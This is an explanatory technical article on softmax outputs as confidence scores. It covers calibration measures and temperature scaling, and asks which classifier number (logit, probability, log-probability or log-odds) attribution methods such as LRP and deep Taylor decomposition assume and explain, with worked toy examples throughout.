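# Softmax outputs as confidence scores, and the assumption that an explained classifier is a positive, real-valued function

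## What does a classifier output, and which number does an explanation explain?

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a medical record, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and in most of these the last layer gives each class a raw score. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the classifier picks the class with the largest number.

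People read a classifier's outputs as confidence, so 0.97 for "malignant" looks like near-certainty. One family of explanation methods divides the output for one class among the input features, so that a doctor can see which pixels of a scan counted towards the result. Some of these methods are derived mathematically from assumptions about the function they divide up. Its value may have to be a single real number, or a positive one, or one that reaches zero when the class is absent. Whether a classifier meets these assumptions depends on which of its numbers is being explained.

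### Four numbers for one class

Write $z_c$ for the raw score of class $c$. This is the **logit**, and it can be any real number. (Statisticians use the same word for the log-odds, defined below. In deep learning it nearly always means the raw score.) With $n$ classes, the **softmax** computes

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{z_j}}$$

Exponentiating makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the terms add to one, so with two or more classes $p_c$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, interpret each output in the usual way, as the amount of confidence that the input belongs to that class. $p_c$ is usually called the **class probability**, whether or not it matches real frequencies. How well it matches them is a separate property called calibration.

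Two more quantities come from taking logarithms. The **log-probability** is $\log p_c$, which is always below zero because $p_c$ is below one. The **log-odds** are $\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$. They compare the class with all the others together: they are zero when $p_c$ is one half, positive above that and negative below, with no limit in either direction. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a paper on tracing a language model's outputs back to its training documents, puts both in terms of the logits. Up to a sign, its formulas are

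$$\log p_c = z_c - \log\sum_{j} e^{z_j}, \qquad \log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = z_c - \log\sum_{j\neq c} e^{z_j}$$

The only difference is whether the sum on the right includes the class's own score. With two classes, the second sum has a single term, so the log-odds are one logit minus the other.

A toy classifier, small enough to check by hand, makes this concrete. It has three features, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, all equal to 1, and three classes:

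$$z_A = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_B = x_2, \qquad z_C = x_2 - x_3$$

Feature $x_1$ raises the logit of class A only, $x_2$ raises all three logits by the same amount, and $x_3$ lowers the logit of class C only. The resulting logits for classes A, B and C are (2, 1, 0). Their exponentials are about 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so the softmax output for class A is 7.389 / 11.107, or about 0.665.

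| Quantity | A | B | C | Possible values | Where it is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1 | 0 | any real number | no fixed meaning |
| Class probability | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | between 0 and 1, ends excluded | nowhere |
| Log-probability | −0.408 | −1.408 | −2.408 | below 0 | nowhere (it nears 0 at certainty) |
| Log-odds | 0.687 | −1.127 | −2.313 | any real number | class as likely as all others together |

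Of the four numbers, only the class probability is always positive, and none is designed to be zero when a class is absent. Class C has a logit of exactly 0 here, yet the classifier still gives it a probability of 9%. That probability would shrink if the other logits grew, but it can't reach zero while the logits are finite.

The four quantities are also scaled differently, which affects how large a feature's contribution appears. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of a prediction supported by two redundant cues. Removing one cue lowers the log-odds by more than a third, from +4.5 to +2.8, but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. This effect is called saturation. When a class probability is very near 0 or 1, even large changes in the logits barely change it. The paper therefore explains the log-odds. Because log-odds are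 infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, it first clips every probability to stay at least 0.0001 away from both ends, which limits the log-odds to about ±9.2.

### Adding the same number to every logit

Suppose a second network looks at the same input and produces the logits (12, 11, 10) where the first produced (2, 1, 0). Its class probabilities are again 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding a number $t$ to every logit multiplies the top and the bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, which cancels:

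$$\frac{e^{z_c+t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+t}} = \frac{e^t\, e^{z_c}}{e^t \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_c$$

This property is called **shift invariance**. A logit of 2 and a logit of 12 can both correspond to a probability of 0.665, so the size of a logit has no fixed meaning by itself.

A lemma in *AutoTool* (2025), a paper on how language-model agents choose their tools, proves the converse, that two sets of logits give the same softmax output only if they differ by the same constant in every class. If the outputs agree, then for every class the ratio of the two exponentials equals the ratio of the two sums, which is the same for all classes. The softmax therefore removes only a common shift and preserves the differences between logits. A class whose logit is 1 higher than another's is always $e$ times, or about 2.72 times, as probable, whether the logits are 2 and 1 or 12 and 11. Scaling the differences does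 change the output, so doubling the toy logits to (4, 2, 0) raises the softmax output for class A from 0.665 to 0.867.

Lerma and Lucas point out that the shift $t$ must be the same for every class but may depend on the input. Feature $x_2$ in the toy classifier produces such a shift. Raising it from 1 to 5 changes the logits to (6, 5, 4) but leaves the probabilities unchanged. The ordinary training loss depends on the logits only through the softmax output, so it does not favor one shift over another. A network's logits can therefore contain a large common component that does not affect any prediction, and a heatmap of a single logit will include it.

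Many commercial language models return a few log-probabilities and no logits. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies when an open model can help explain a closed one, notes that the constant separating logits from log-probabilities cannot then be recovered, but that it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another. In the toy case, the constant is 2.408 for the first network and 12.408 for the second, but the difference between the log-probabilities of A and B is −0.408 − (−1.408) = 1 in both.

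### The one number that an attribution divides

An **attribution**, also called "relevance" or "contribution", is a number given to each input feature for its part in an output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) sets up the problem in the form most later work uses. A network has one output per class. The user picks a target class, usually the correct one, and the method returns one value per feature for that output alone. For images, the values make a heatmap, commonly with red for features that raise the output and blue for features that lower it. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) gives a typical example in which a network classifies a picture as "boat" and the heatmap marks in red the pixels most relevant to that answer.

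Their tutorial also separates two questions about a heatmap. Sensitivity analysis squares the slope of the output with respect to each pixel, which shows what would make the image more or less of a car. A decomposition divides the output's value among the pixels, which is meant to show what makes the image a car in the first place. Adding a constant to the function changes its value but not its slopes, so a decomposition requires a defined zero point.

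Explaining a classifier with many outputs starts by reducing them to a single number. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) write the trained model as a function $f$ that takes a list of features and returns one real-valued score, which can be read as the amount of evidence for or against a class. This $f$ is the **explained function**. Defining it requires choosing a class and a scale, and the choice of scale often goes unstated.

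Published definitions differ on the scale. For problems with many classes, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define $f$ as the logit of the target class. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) allows either the logit or the softmax probability. Nguyen's framework, discussed below, lists the log-probability as the standard choice for a classifier. Implementations also vary. The original description of Grad-CAM, a method that builds coarse heatmaps from gradients deep inside an image network, uses logits, but Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, found implementations that use probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) criticizes current methods in general for not clearly distinguishing the two. Some of this is carelessness,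 but there is also a real disagreement about what the network's output is. One can treat the logits as the intended output and the softmax as a convenient way to display them, or treat the probabilities as the output and the logits as an intermediate step.

The toy classifier shows why the choice matters. Occlusion, a simple attribution method, sets one feature to zero and records how far the explained function falls. Setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the logit of A from 2 to 1 but leaves its probability at 0.665. Setting $x_3$ to zero leaves the logit at 2 but lowers the probability to 0.576, because the logit of class C rises. The correct attribution is therefore nonzero for $x_2$ and zero for $x_3$ when occlusion is applied to the logit, and the reverse when it is applied to the probability.

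*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a similar effect in a real network, the open language model OLMoE-1B-7B. Such a model is a classifier whose classes are all the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the slope of the explained function along a straight line from a blank input to the real one, to 120 factual questions. Nguyen kept the model, the questions and the chosen token the same and changed only the explained function, which was the logit, the probability or the log-probability. Nguyen then compared the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.62 between the logit and the probability, 0.57 between the logit and the log-probability, and 0.47 between the log-probability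 and the probability.

That last figure is surprising because the log-probability is just the logarithm of the probability. At any single input, their gradients differ only by a factor that is the same for every feature, so they rank the features identically. But Integrated Gradients sums gradients along a path of inputs, and this factor, which is the probability itself, changes along the path. The probability version therefore gives most weight to the part of the path where the token's probability is already high.

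These correlations probably overstate the effect somewhat, because some of the reshuffling could be numerical error in Integrated Gradients. Its attributions should add up to the change in the model's output, but in a separate test on 60 of the questions they typically missed by 47% to 121%, depending on the number of steps. Still, changing the explained function seems to disturb a ranking about as much as changing the attribution method. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, though that set-up is too different from this one for a strict comparison.

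### Two assumptions about the explained function

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), one of the most widely used families of decomposition rules, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They assume that the classifier returns one real number, with the threshold at zero. A positive value means that the class is present, a negative value means that it is absent, and zero means maximal uncertainty. They add that a probability fits this scheme after subtracting 0.5, which is true for a yes-or-no classifier but can fail with three classes. For example, logits of (0.5, 0, 0) give the first class the highest probability, 0.452, but subtracting 0.5 makes its value negative, which would mean that the class is absent.

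*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) derives similar rules from a Taylor expansion at each neuron, but requires more of the function being explained. The function must be positive, and zero must mean that the object is absent. A value above zero means that the object is present with some probability or in some amount, such as the number of times it occurs in the picture. The derivation relies on zero because the expansion starts from a root point, an input at which the function is zero, and the relevances should add up to the full value of the function, a requirement known as conservation.

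Zero means "undecided" in the 2015 LRP paper and "nothing there" in the deep Taylor paper. The log-odds match the LRP meaning well, since they are zero exactly when the probability is one half. No number in the toy classifier matches the deep Taylor meaning. The probability is always above zero, and although the logit of class C is zero, adding 10 to all three logits makes it 10 without changing the probabilities.

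## How far can the softmax output be trusted as confidence?

In practice, people read only the largest class probability, called the **maximum softmax probability**, as confidence. How far it can be trusted depends on how it is used. A hospital that passes its least certain scans to a radiologist needs right answers to score higher than wrong ones. A doctor who weighs an 80% chance of cancer against the risks of surgery needs cancer to be present in 80% of such cases. A score can meet the first need and fail the second, because it can rank answers well even when its probabilities are wrong. A classifier built for chest X-rays should also give a low score to a picture of a knee.

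### Measuring a confidence score

The usual measure of ranking is the **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC also measures how well scores detect **out-of-distribution** inputs, which are unlike the training data. In that case, it compares familiar and unfamiliar inputs instead of right and wrong answers.

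**Calibration** is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency, and the usual measure of how far a classifier falls short of it is the **expected calibration error** (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

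Here $n$ is the number of predictions and $B_m$ is the set of them in bin $m$. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions at only two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 75 | 60 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 25 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The ECE is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.125. The AUROC compares each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 900 pairs and ties in 1,050. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (900 + 525) / 2,100, or about 68%.

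Replacing every 0.9 with 0.8 and every 0.6 with 0.4 reduces the ECE to zero, but the AUROC stays at 68% because the order of the scores hasn't changed. A classifier that is right 70% of the time and reports 0.7 for every input is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its scores are useless for ranking, with an AUROC of 50%.

### The 2016 baseline and the 2017 correction

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested a very simple detector, the maximum softmax probability of ordinary trained classifiers. They measured how well this number alone separated correctly classified test examples from misclassified ones. The AUROC was 97% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 93% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 87% on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). The same number also separated CIFAR-10 images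 from unfamiliar inputs, photographs of scenes, with an AUROC of 95%.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also warned against reading the value by itself. Misclassified CIFAR-10 images had an average maximum probability of 80%, and random noise given to the digit classifier averaged 91%. The AUROC for telling noise from digits was still 90%, because real digits usually scored even higher. A score of 91% therefore means little unless one knows what the classifier typically gives familiar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the high probabilities to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability.

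An AUROC of 93% also makes the method sound more useful than it would be in practice. The classifier got only about 5% of the CIFAR-10 test images wrong. If someone checked the images in order, starting with the least confident, 43% of those checked would be real errors, averaged over the list. That is far better than 5%, but most of the images flagged would have been classified correctly. The method also nearly failed when the unfamiliar data looked similar to the training data. For a grammar tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on blogs, the AUROC was 61%.

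A year later, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured how far networks' stated probabilities were from real frequencies. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.53%, against 4.85% for LeNet, a smaller, older design. They attributed the problem to the training loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the correct class. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce this loss further only by raising the probabilities it assigns to the correct classes. In one run, the test loss got worse late in training while the test error fell from 29% to 27%, so the network became more accurate as its probabilities became less reliable. They also found that greater depth, greater width and weaker regularization were each associated with worse calibration, though they did not claim that these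 caused it.

Their remedy, **temperature scaling**, divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the value that minimizes the loss on held-out labelled examples, and the network itself doesn't change. The predicted class also stays the same, because dividing the logits by a positive $T$ preserves their order. Softmax preserves it too, since exponentiation is increasing and all classes share the same denominator. For the toy classifier with logits (2, 1, 0), $T = 2$ lowers the probability of class A from 0.665 to 0.506, but A remains the predicted class. In the 110-layer network, dividing by $T$ reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible correction, applying a full matrix to the logits, overfitted the held-out data and raised the ECE to 25.49%.

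Temperature scaling keeps the order of classes within one input, but with three or more classes it can change how inputs rank by confidence. For example, inputs with logits (4, 0, 0) and (3, 0, −20) have maximum probabilities of 0.965 and 0.953. At $T = 2$ these become 0.787 and 0.818, so the second input now has the higher confidence. This seems to matter little in practice. In a 2026 comparison described below, temperature scaling left the average AUROC for detecting errors at 0.876.

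Image classifiers are no longer generally overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer networks (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones on the thousand-class ImageNet benchmark. The newer ones were underconfident, as they were right more often than their probabilities implied. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038. Temperature scaling still worked on ordinary test images, cutting ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016, presumably with $T$ now below 1.

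Temperature scaling can worsen calibration when the test images differ too much from the ones used to choose $T$. On ImageNet images with heavy artificial corruption, it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest severity and by 0.034 at the highest. This makes sense for an underconfident network, because corruption lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence, which cancels some of the underconfidence. A temperature chosen to raise confidence on clean images then raises it too far.

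de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, found a similar limit in networks that label every pixel of a street scene. When they moved from clear daytime images to fog, rain, snow and night, the networks' errors roughly doubled or tripled, but their calibration error grew about fortyfold. A temperature tuned on the clear images helped only slightly. The best network at telling the bad-weather images from the familiar ones was a small ResNet-18, and more accurate networks tended to do worse at it. Perhaps a network that copes well with fog also reacts less to it.

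### Confidence far from the training data

For one common type of network, high confidence on some unfamiliar inputs is a mathematical certainty. Most image networks use the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network made of ReLUs and linear layers divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, asked what happens when one multiplies an input $x$ by a larger and larger number $\alpha$. Beyond some point, $\alpha x$ stays in a single region for good. There the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed, and the difference between two logits is

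$$z_k - z_j = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

Unless the two slopes are equal, this difference grows without limit, so the softmax output of the class with the steepest slope approaches 1. The proof covers almost every direction $x$ and requires only that no two classes have identical slopes in a region. This condition very likely holds in a normally trained network. The toy classifier behaves the same way. Multiplying its three features by 10 gives logits of (20, 10, 0) and a probability of 0.99995 for class A.

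Temperature scaling doesn't help, since dividing the slopes by $T$ only delays the approach to 1. The overconfidence also depends on how the network computes its logits. Hein and colleagues analyse radial basis function networks, whose logits all shrink towards zero with distance from the training examples, so the softmax gives every class about the same probability far away. For ReLU networks, they propose extra training on noise images, with a penalty for confident answers. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding a class that provably receives nearly all the probability far from the data.

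Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem applies only when inputs can grow without limit, and pixel values are bounded. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) builds on this point. If softmax confidence contained no information about unfamiliarity, it would detect unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 50%. Published results range from 75% to 99%, and methods designed for this task typically add only 1 to 5 points.

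Their explanation concerns the last hidden layer. Write $h$ for the list of features there and $w_k$ for the weights of class $k$. Ignoring constants, the logit is

$$z_k = \|w_k\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between $h$ and $w_k$. Training tunes the features to patterns that distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar image seldom contains these patterns strongly or in the usual combinations, so $h$ tends to be short and to point away from every class. A short $h$ shrinks all the differences between logits, exactly as a high temperature would. Training also spreads the class directions $w_k$ roughly evenly, which leaves a large region of low confidence between them. To test whether this spacing matters, Pearce and colleagues froze the class directions of a small digit classifier in several arrangements. Accuracy on digits stayed near 99.5% in all of them, but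 only the evenly spaced and the freely trained arrangements were good at detecting pictures of clothing.

They argue that two-dimensional plots of runaway confidence are misleading because the obvious way to make an outlier on a plot is to scale up a point's coordinates, whereas scaling up a digit's pixel values just makes the digit brighter. In another test, they gave a digit classifier about 100 million random black-and-white patterns of 9 × 9 pixels. The patterns with the highest confidence contained noisy traces of digits.

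Pearce and colleagues also tried to measure how much each cause contributes to the remaining failures. For ResNet-18 networks each trained on one of five datasets, the entropy of the softmax output (defined below) detected images from the other datasets with an average AUROC of 88.4%. A density model, which estimates how common a given $h$ is in the training data, reached 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to the softmax, which can extrapolate as in Hein's theorem or give low confidence to familiar images that are ambiguous. They attribute the 7.4 points still separating the density model from 100% to unfamiliar images that produce the same features as familiar ones, which no score computed from the logits could tell apart. Since this assumes a near-perfect density model, 7.4 is probably an upper estimate. Pretrained networks did much better, with an average of 99.0% for the maximum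 softmax probability, although telling flowers from satellite images is an easy version of the task.

The two papers are consistent. Hein and colleagues prove that some inputs produce extremely high confidence, and Pearce and colleagues measure how often ordinary unfamiliar images do the same. Someone who searches for such inputs will find them, as the attacks described below confirm.

### Other scores from the same logits

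Several other confidence scores can be computed from the same logits with little extra computation. The **margin** is the largest logit minus the second largest. The **entropy**, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, is high when the probability is spread over many classes. The **maximum logit** is the largest logit before the softmax is applied. The **energy score**, $\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, is the logarithm of the softmax's denominator.

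*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) compares all of these scores on the same models. The last column of the table gives each score's average AUROC for detecting errors, over four image networks and four datasets with three runs each. The middle columns show each score computed from the toy classifier's logits and from the same logits plus 10.

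| Score | Logits (2, 1, 0) | Logits (12, 11, 10) | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.876 |
| Margin | 1 | 1 | 0.874 |
| Entropy (low means confident) | 0.832 | 0.832 | 0.870 |
| Maximum logit | 2 | 12 | 0.804 |
| Energy score | 2.408 | 12.408 | 0.784 |

The three scores that do not change when all logits shift by the same amount did clearly better than the two that do. Subtracting the energy score from each logit gives the softmax log-probabilities and discards the overall level of the logits. *VOLTA* (2026) describes the same relation by treating log softmax confidence as a special case of the energy score, computed after shifting the logits by their maximum.

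The overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, seems to be mostly noise for detecting errors, which fits the fact that the training loss does not constrain it. It could help detect unfamiliar inputs, since weak features might lower all the logits together, but the evidence for this is thin. On 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, Kalita and Singh found that the energy score and the maximum softmax probability were almost equally good at detecting photographs of house numbers (0.889 and 0.890) and CIFAR-100 images (0.853 for both). For models that match images with text, *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that the softmax version generally separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than the maximum logit. In the benchmarks in *CORE* (2026), logit-based scores as a group have the advantage of behaving more consistently across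 network designs than scores based on distances between features.

Normalization also excludes the answer "none of these", because the probabilities must add to one even when no class fits. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease images, instead tests a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so that all of the outputs can be low at once.

Kalita and Singh mainly investigated whether checking a prediction's stability adds anything. They altered each image in six mild ways, such as a two-degree rotation or a slight blur, and combined how often the predicted class stayed the same with how much the confidence moved into a consistency score. This took 8 to 15 times as much computing time as the maximum softmax probability and detected errors less well (0.819 against 0.876), because a small alteration can change the predicted class only if the margin is small, and the margin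 is already available from the original image. Among images with similar margins, the size of the change in the logits predicted errors barely better than chance (0.515).

The consistency score did help when something had distorted the confidence itself. With noisy images, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.38, and the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. But combining it with confidence improved detection only when the researchers had labelled examples of similar noise to learn from. The consistency score had its largest advantage on adversarial attacks, which change pixels by tiny amounts to cause an error. The maximum softmax probability separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.37 under the weakest attack and 0.02 under the strongest, both below the 0.5 expected by chance, because the attack makes the network very confident in the wrong class. The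 consistency score reached 0.83 and 0.73. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it, though only 6% to 9% of such attacks still changed the prediction.

For ordinary errors on familiar data, the 2016 baseline remains hard to beat. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) still uses it as the confidence score and changes only the training. In Kalita and Singh's tests, the margin beat it for some groups of networks, but by 0.005 at most. Among the scores computed from altered copies of the image, only the average confidence over several shifted and mirrored copies beat it, at 0.939 against 0.920 on the networks trained on CIFAR-10.

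### Token probabilities in language models

A language model also assigns a softmax probability to each token it writes, but this is the probability that the token comes next, not the probability that the answer is right. A model asked for the capital of Australia might divide its probability among "Canberra", "The" and "It", each of which could begin a correct answer. A low probability for "Canberra" would then reflect uncertainty about how to word the answer rather than about which city is the capital.

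Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared two older OpenAI models on medical exam questions. On questions where GPT-4 gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. The earlier GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at similar probabilities.

For free-form answers, researchers use several substitutes. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) sets out three of them:

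- Token probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For three tokens at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 it is about 0.55, while their plain product is 0.16 and would keep shrinking as the answer got longer.
- P(True) comes from showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true, and reading the probability of the token "True".
- Self-consistency is the share of several sampled answers, ten in this case, that agree with the answer in question.

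One can also simply ask the model for a number, which researchers call verbalized or stated confidence.

Language models tend to be better calibrated before they are trained as assistants. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) groups sampled answers by meaning and finds that base models, which are trained only to predict text, are nearly always well calibrated over these meanings, even with under a billion parameters. This holds when they answer immediately, but they become underconfident when they reason first. In one family of models based on Mistral-7B, fine-tuning on example answers harmed calibration much less than direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the answers that people prefer.

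Other results suggest that the damage builds up over successive stages of training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to produce random outputs with specified frequencies and measured how far the outputs were from those frequencies, on a scale from 0 to 1. For OLMo-2, an open model whose training stages are all public, the distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after fine-tuning on examples, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Matching requested frequencies is a different skill from knowing when an answer is right, but both depend on the same token probabilities.

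What training rewards may be part of the cause. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the argument that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess is never worse than abstaining. The chat format may also contribute. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), assistants often open with a word such as "Certainly", and the probability of that first token predicts accuracy poorly.

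Further training can correct much of this miscalibration. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), a model trained with DPO had a calibration error of 0.195. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.113, and fine-tuning aimed at calibration reduced it to 0.024. The same experiments showed that a well-calibrated model can still be useless. Training on the calibration error alone reduced it almost to zero but left the model guessing, with 25% accuracy.

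Studies comparing token probability with stated confidence have reached opposite conclusions about which is the better measure, and Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, give a likely reason. Using five open models and four sets of questions, they held each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured its token probability. After the bare question, the average token probability was 0.149 and its AUROC was 0.568, below the 0.702 of stated confidence. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, the average rose to 0.732 and the AUROC to 0.757, higher than that of stated confidence. The ECE was almost the same in both cases (0.309 and 0.308), even though the token probabilities were mostly too low after the bare question and always too high, on average, after the original prompt.

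Agreement between samples, or self-consistency, is not clearly a better measure of confidence either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini, a small older OpenAI model, on 50 very hard science questions. Self-consistency had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but stated confidence was better for choosing which questions to leave unanswered. With only 50 questions, all these differences are within the margin of error. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows that the ranking of different models by calibration can also reverse after controlling for their accuracy.

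Stated confidence can be far off, and correcting it may leave little information about which answers are right. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate texts for emotional dominance, and the ECE of its stated confidence was 0.624. Temperature scaling reduced this only to 0.351, while Platt scaling, which also adds a constant to the log-odds, reduced it to 0.005. Temperature scaling can't move a confidence from above one half to below it, and judging by the figures, it seems to have pushed everything to about 0.5, which would imply an accuracy of about 15%. The average squared error after Platt scaling was 0.130, and reporting 15% for every text would give about 0.127. If that reading is correct, the corrected confidence was almost perfectly calibrated but gave almost no information about which ratings were right.

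Training a model to state its confidence better also improves the confidence scores computed from its token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has models express confidence as a digit from 0 to 9, then averages all ten digits, weighted by their softmax probabilities, rather than using only the digit the model writes. Calibration training raised the AUROC of this average from 83.6% to 87.7% on familiar kinds of questions. The same training reduced the ECE of a second score, the stated confidence averaged over sampled answers that agreed, from 17.6% to 9.7% on familiar questions and from 30.5% to 18.2% on unfamiliar ones.

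## Why do decomposition methods assume a positive function?

Decomposition methods divide the value of the explained function into shares, one for each input feature. Deep Taylor decomposition assumes a positive function mainly because it doesn't allow negative shares, and shares that aren't negative can't add up to a negative total. LRP, which an overlapping group of researchers published five months earlier, allows shares of either sign, so it only needs the function to be real-valued.

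### Relevance with and without a sign

Bach and colleagues treat an output of zero as "undecided", so a root point lies on the decision boundary. A pixel's relevance measures how far and in which direction it moved the classifier from being undecided. They consider a rule that divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each pixel's contribution. The shares add up to the output, but Bach and colleagues reject the rule because every share has the same sign as the output, which they consider unrealistic for many classification problems.

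Experiments with handwritten digits show why the sign of a relevance value is useful. When the score for "9" was explained on images of a 4, the gap at the top of the 4 had negative relevance, because a 9 would have a stroke there. In another test, relevances for "8" were computed on images of a 3, and the pixels with the most negative values were inverted first. The score for "3" fell sharply, and partway through the process the network classified the images as 8s. This worked less well for turning 4s into 9s, where the score for "9" rose only moderately. Still, the negative relevances contained information about what kept the network from choosing the other class.

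Bach and colleagues' scheme allows for probabilities, but they ignored the final softmax in the first of their digit networks and decomposed the logits. Logits can be negative, as the scheme requires, but a logit of zero is not a decision threshold in a ten-class network.

Montavon and colleagues take an output of zero to mean that the object is absent, so a root point is an image without the object. In their example, a photograph of a building among trees, a good root point would be the same photograph with only the building blurred.

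### What makes a heatmap consistent?

The deep Taylor paper defines three properties of a heatmap. Write $R_p(x)$ for the relevance of pixel $p$ in image $x$.

- A heatmap is **conservative** if its relevances add up to the function value for every image: $f(x) = \sum_p R_p(x)$.
- It is **positive** if no relevance is below zero: $R_p(x) \ge 0$ for every image and pixel.
- It is **consistent** if it is both conservative and positive.

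A sum of nonnegative numbers can't be negative, so no consistent heatmap exists for an image where $f(x) < 0$. If $f(x) = 0$, every relevance must be zero, since a single positive one would make the sum positive. An image without the object therefore has an empty heatmap. Conservation alone would not guarantee this, because relevances of +5 and −5 also add up to zero.

The same requirement rules out evidence against the class. Montavon and colleagues state that positivity means assuming the model contains no contradictory evidence. In the example of the 4, the gap at the top could not have negative relevance for "9", however much it lowered the score. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues accept that some features may contradict an uncertain prediction, and they recommend a rule with negative relevance for such cases. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) instead rewrites the network as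 a positive and a negative stream, both with non-negative weights, and computes separate relevances for evidence for and against the prediction.

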